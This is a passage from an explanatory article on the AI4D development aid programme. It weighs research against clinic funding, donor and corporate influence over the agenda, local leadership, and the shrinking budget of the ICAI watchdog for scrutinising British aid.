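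A better argument for funding research is that it can help far more people than a service of the same cost. The FCDO cites the malaria research it funds, which brought 19 treatments to market and, by its estimate, saved more than 1.8 million lives. Clinics need new funding every year, while a drug or a good speech dataset can be used by people far outside the original project. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, made a similar argument in March for supporting countries' own systems. She said in *Foreign Secretary statement on International Development* that partner countries want to educate their own children, so Britain should help with teacher training and curriculum design.

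Researchers tested malaria drugs in trials before anyone distributed a billion doses, whereas AI4D has not yet shown that its tools make people healthier or less poor. It may still do so, and funders can't get that proof without first paying for research. That justifies finishing the trials and keeping the programme at roughly its current size, but present evidence doesn't justify moving money from clinics to expand it.

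The choice is also less stark for some grants. A maternal health dataset in five languages, or a fair trial of a service that finds urgent messages from pregnant women, is effectively health spending, and would be much easier to justify to a midwife in Malawi than another conference on AI principles.

### Who sets the agenda

AI4D promises local leadership, and Cooper promised "partnership not paternalism" for British aid in general. But senior British and Canadian officials approve AI4D's plans, and British ministers choose the summit where they announce them. At the New Delhi panel, a deputy prime minister announced an African languages project before the African woman who runs it had spoken about her call for proposals.

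Companies have influence too. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helps fund the Languages Hub and the trials of whether AI tools work. When the UK government announced those trials in October 2025, it quoted a Google.org executive on the need to learn "what works, what doesn't, and why". Google sells AI, so it gains if the trials find that AI works. Microsoft's credits encourage small African teams to build on Microsoft's cloud, where they may stay as paying customers.

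None of this proves that a funder has distorted a result or chosen a language. J-PAL and IDinsight would damage their reputations by skewing a trial's results to please Google, and publishing their methods before the results come in would make that harder to do. Masakhane's founders were working on African languages years before these donors arrived, so the donors adopted at least part of an African agenda.

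Grantees have also had some say in how AI4D works. In September 2024, AI4D brought them together in Dakar at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers, to help design how the programme would measure its results. The donors discussed joint investments among themselves at the same event.

ICAI's *Annual report 2025-26* found that British aid had made limited progress on giving local organisations more control, and that British compliance rules in Sudan kept money from groups that could have used it well. IDRC's financial checks protect public money but may have a similar effect on small language groups.

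AI4D could give researchers from Africa and Asia seats on the committee that approves its budgets. Current grantees would have a conflict of interest, but former grantees and scholars who have never applied would not. AI4D could also publish who first proposed each project. If nearly all the ideas came from Ottawa, London or Seattle, it would be wrong to call the projects "locally led".

The aid cuts make this dispute more pressing. When a government withdraws funding, the funders most able to replace it are large foundations and technology companies. If the Languages Hub lost its UK funding, it could survive on support from the Gates Foundation, Google and Microsoft, but it would find it harder to say no to them.

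### A smaller watchdog

ICAI could examine questions like these from outside the FCDO, but it also has less money. After the government reviewed whether to keep it, ICAI learned in March 2026 that it would continue with 40% less funding for its reviews. Its budget for staff and running costs fell by more than 40% in real terms. The FCDO has told Parliament that it will keep funding ICAI as the main independent evaluator of British aid.

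The FCDO sets aside £1.68 million a year for ICAI, according to its accounts. Outside researchers cost between £258,000 and £379,000 for each of ICAI's three full reviews in 2025/26, so a study of AI4D alone could take about a fifth of its annual budget. ICAI is unlikely to spend so much on a £53 million programme when it has billions of pounds of aid to scrutinise. The government has also widened ICAI's remit to cover British expertise and influence as well as spending. AI isn't a separate topic in its plans for 2026/27, which include violence against women, refugee-hosting countries and Britain's development partnerships, though the last of these might touch on AI4D.

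That leaves scrutiny of AI4D largely to Parliament and the FCDO's annual reviews, which the programme's own managers lead. Information has been slow to reach MPs. Bond's *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* criticises the government for releasing its country budgets on the day Parliament rose for the summer, with no breakdown of spending within the central departments. In September the International Development Committee asked McNeill and Dyer 78 questions, and AI came up only because McNeill mentioned it. With almost no effort, the committee could submit a single written question asking for AI4D's budget for each year to 2029 and its second annual review.
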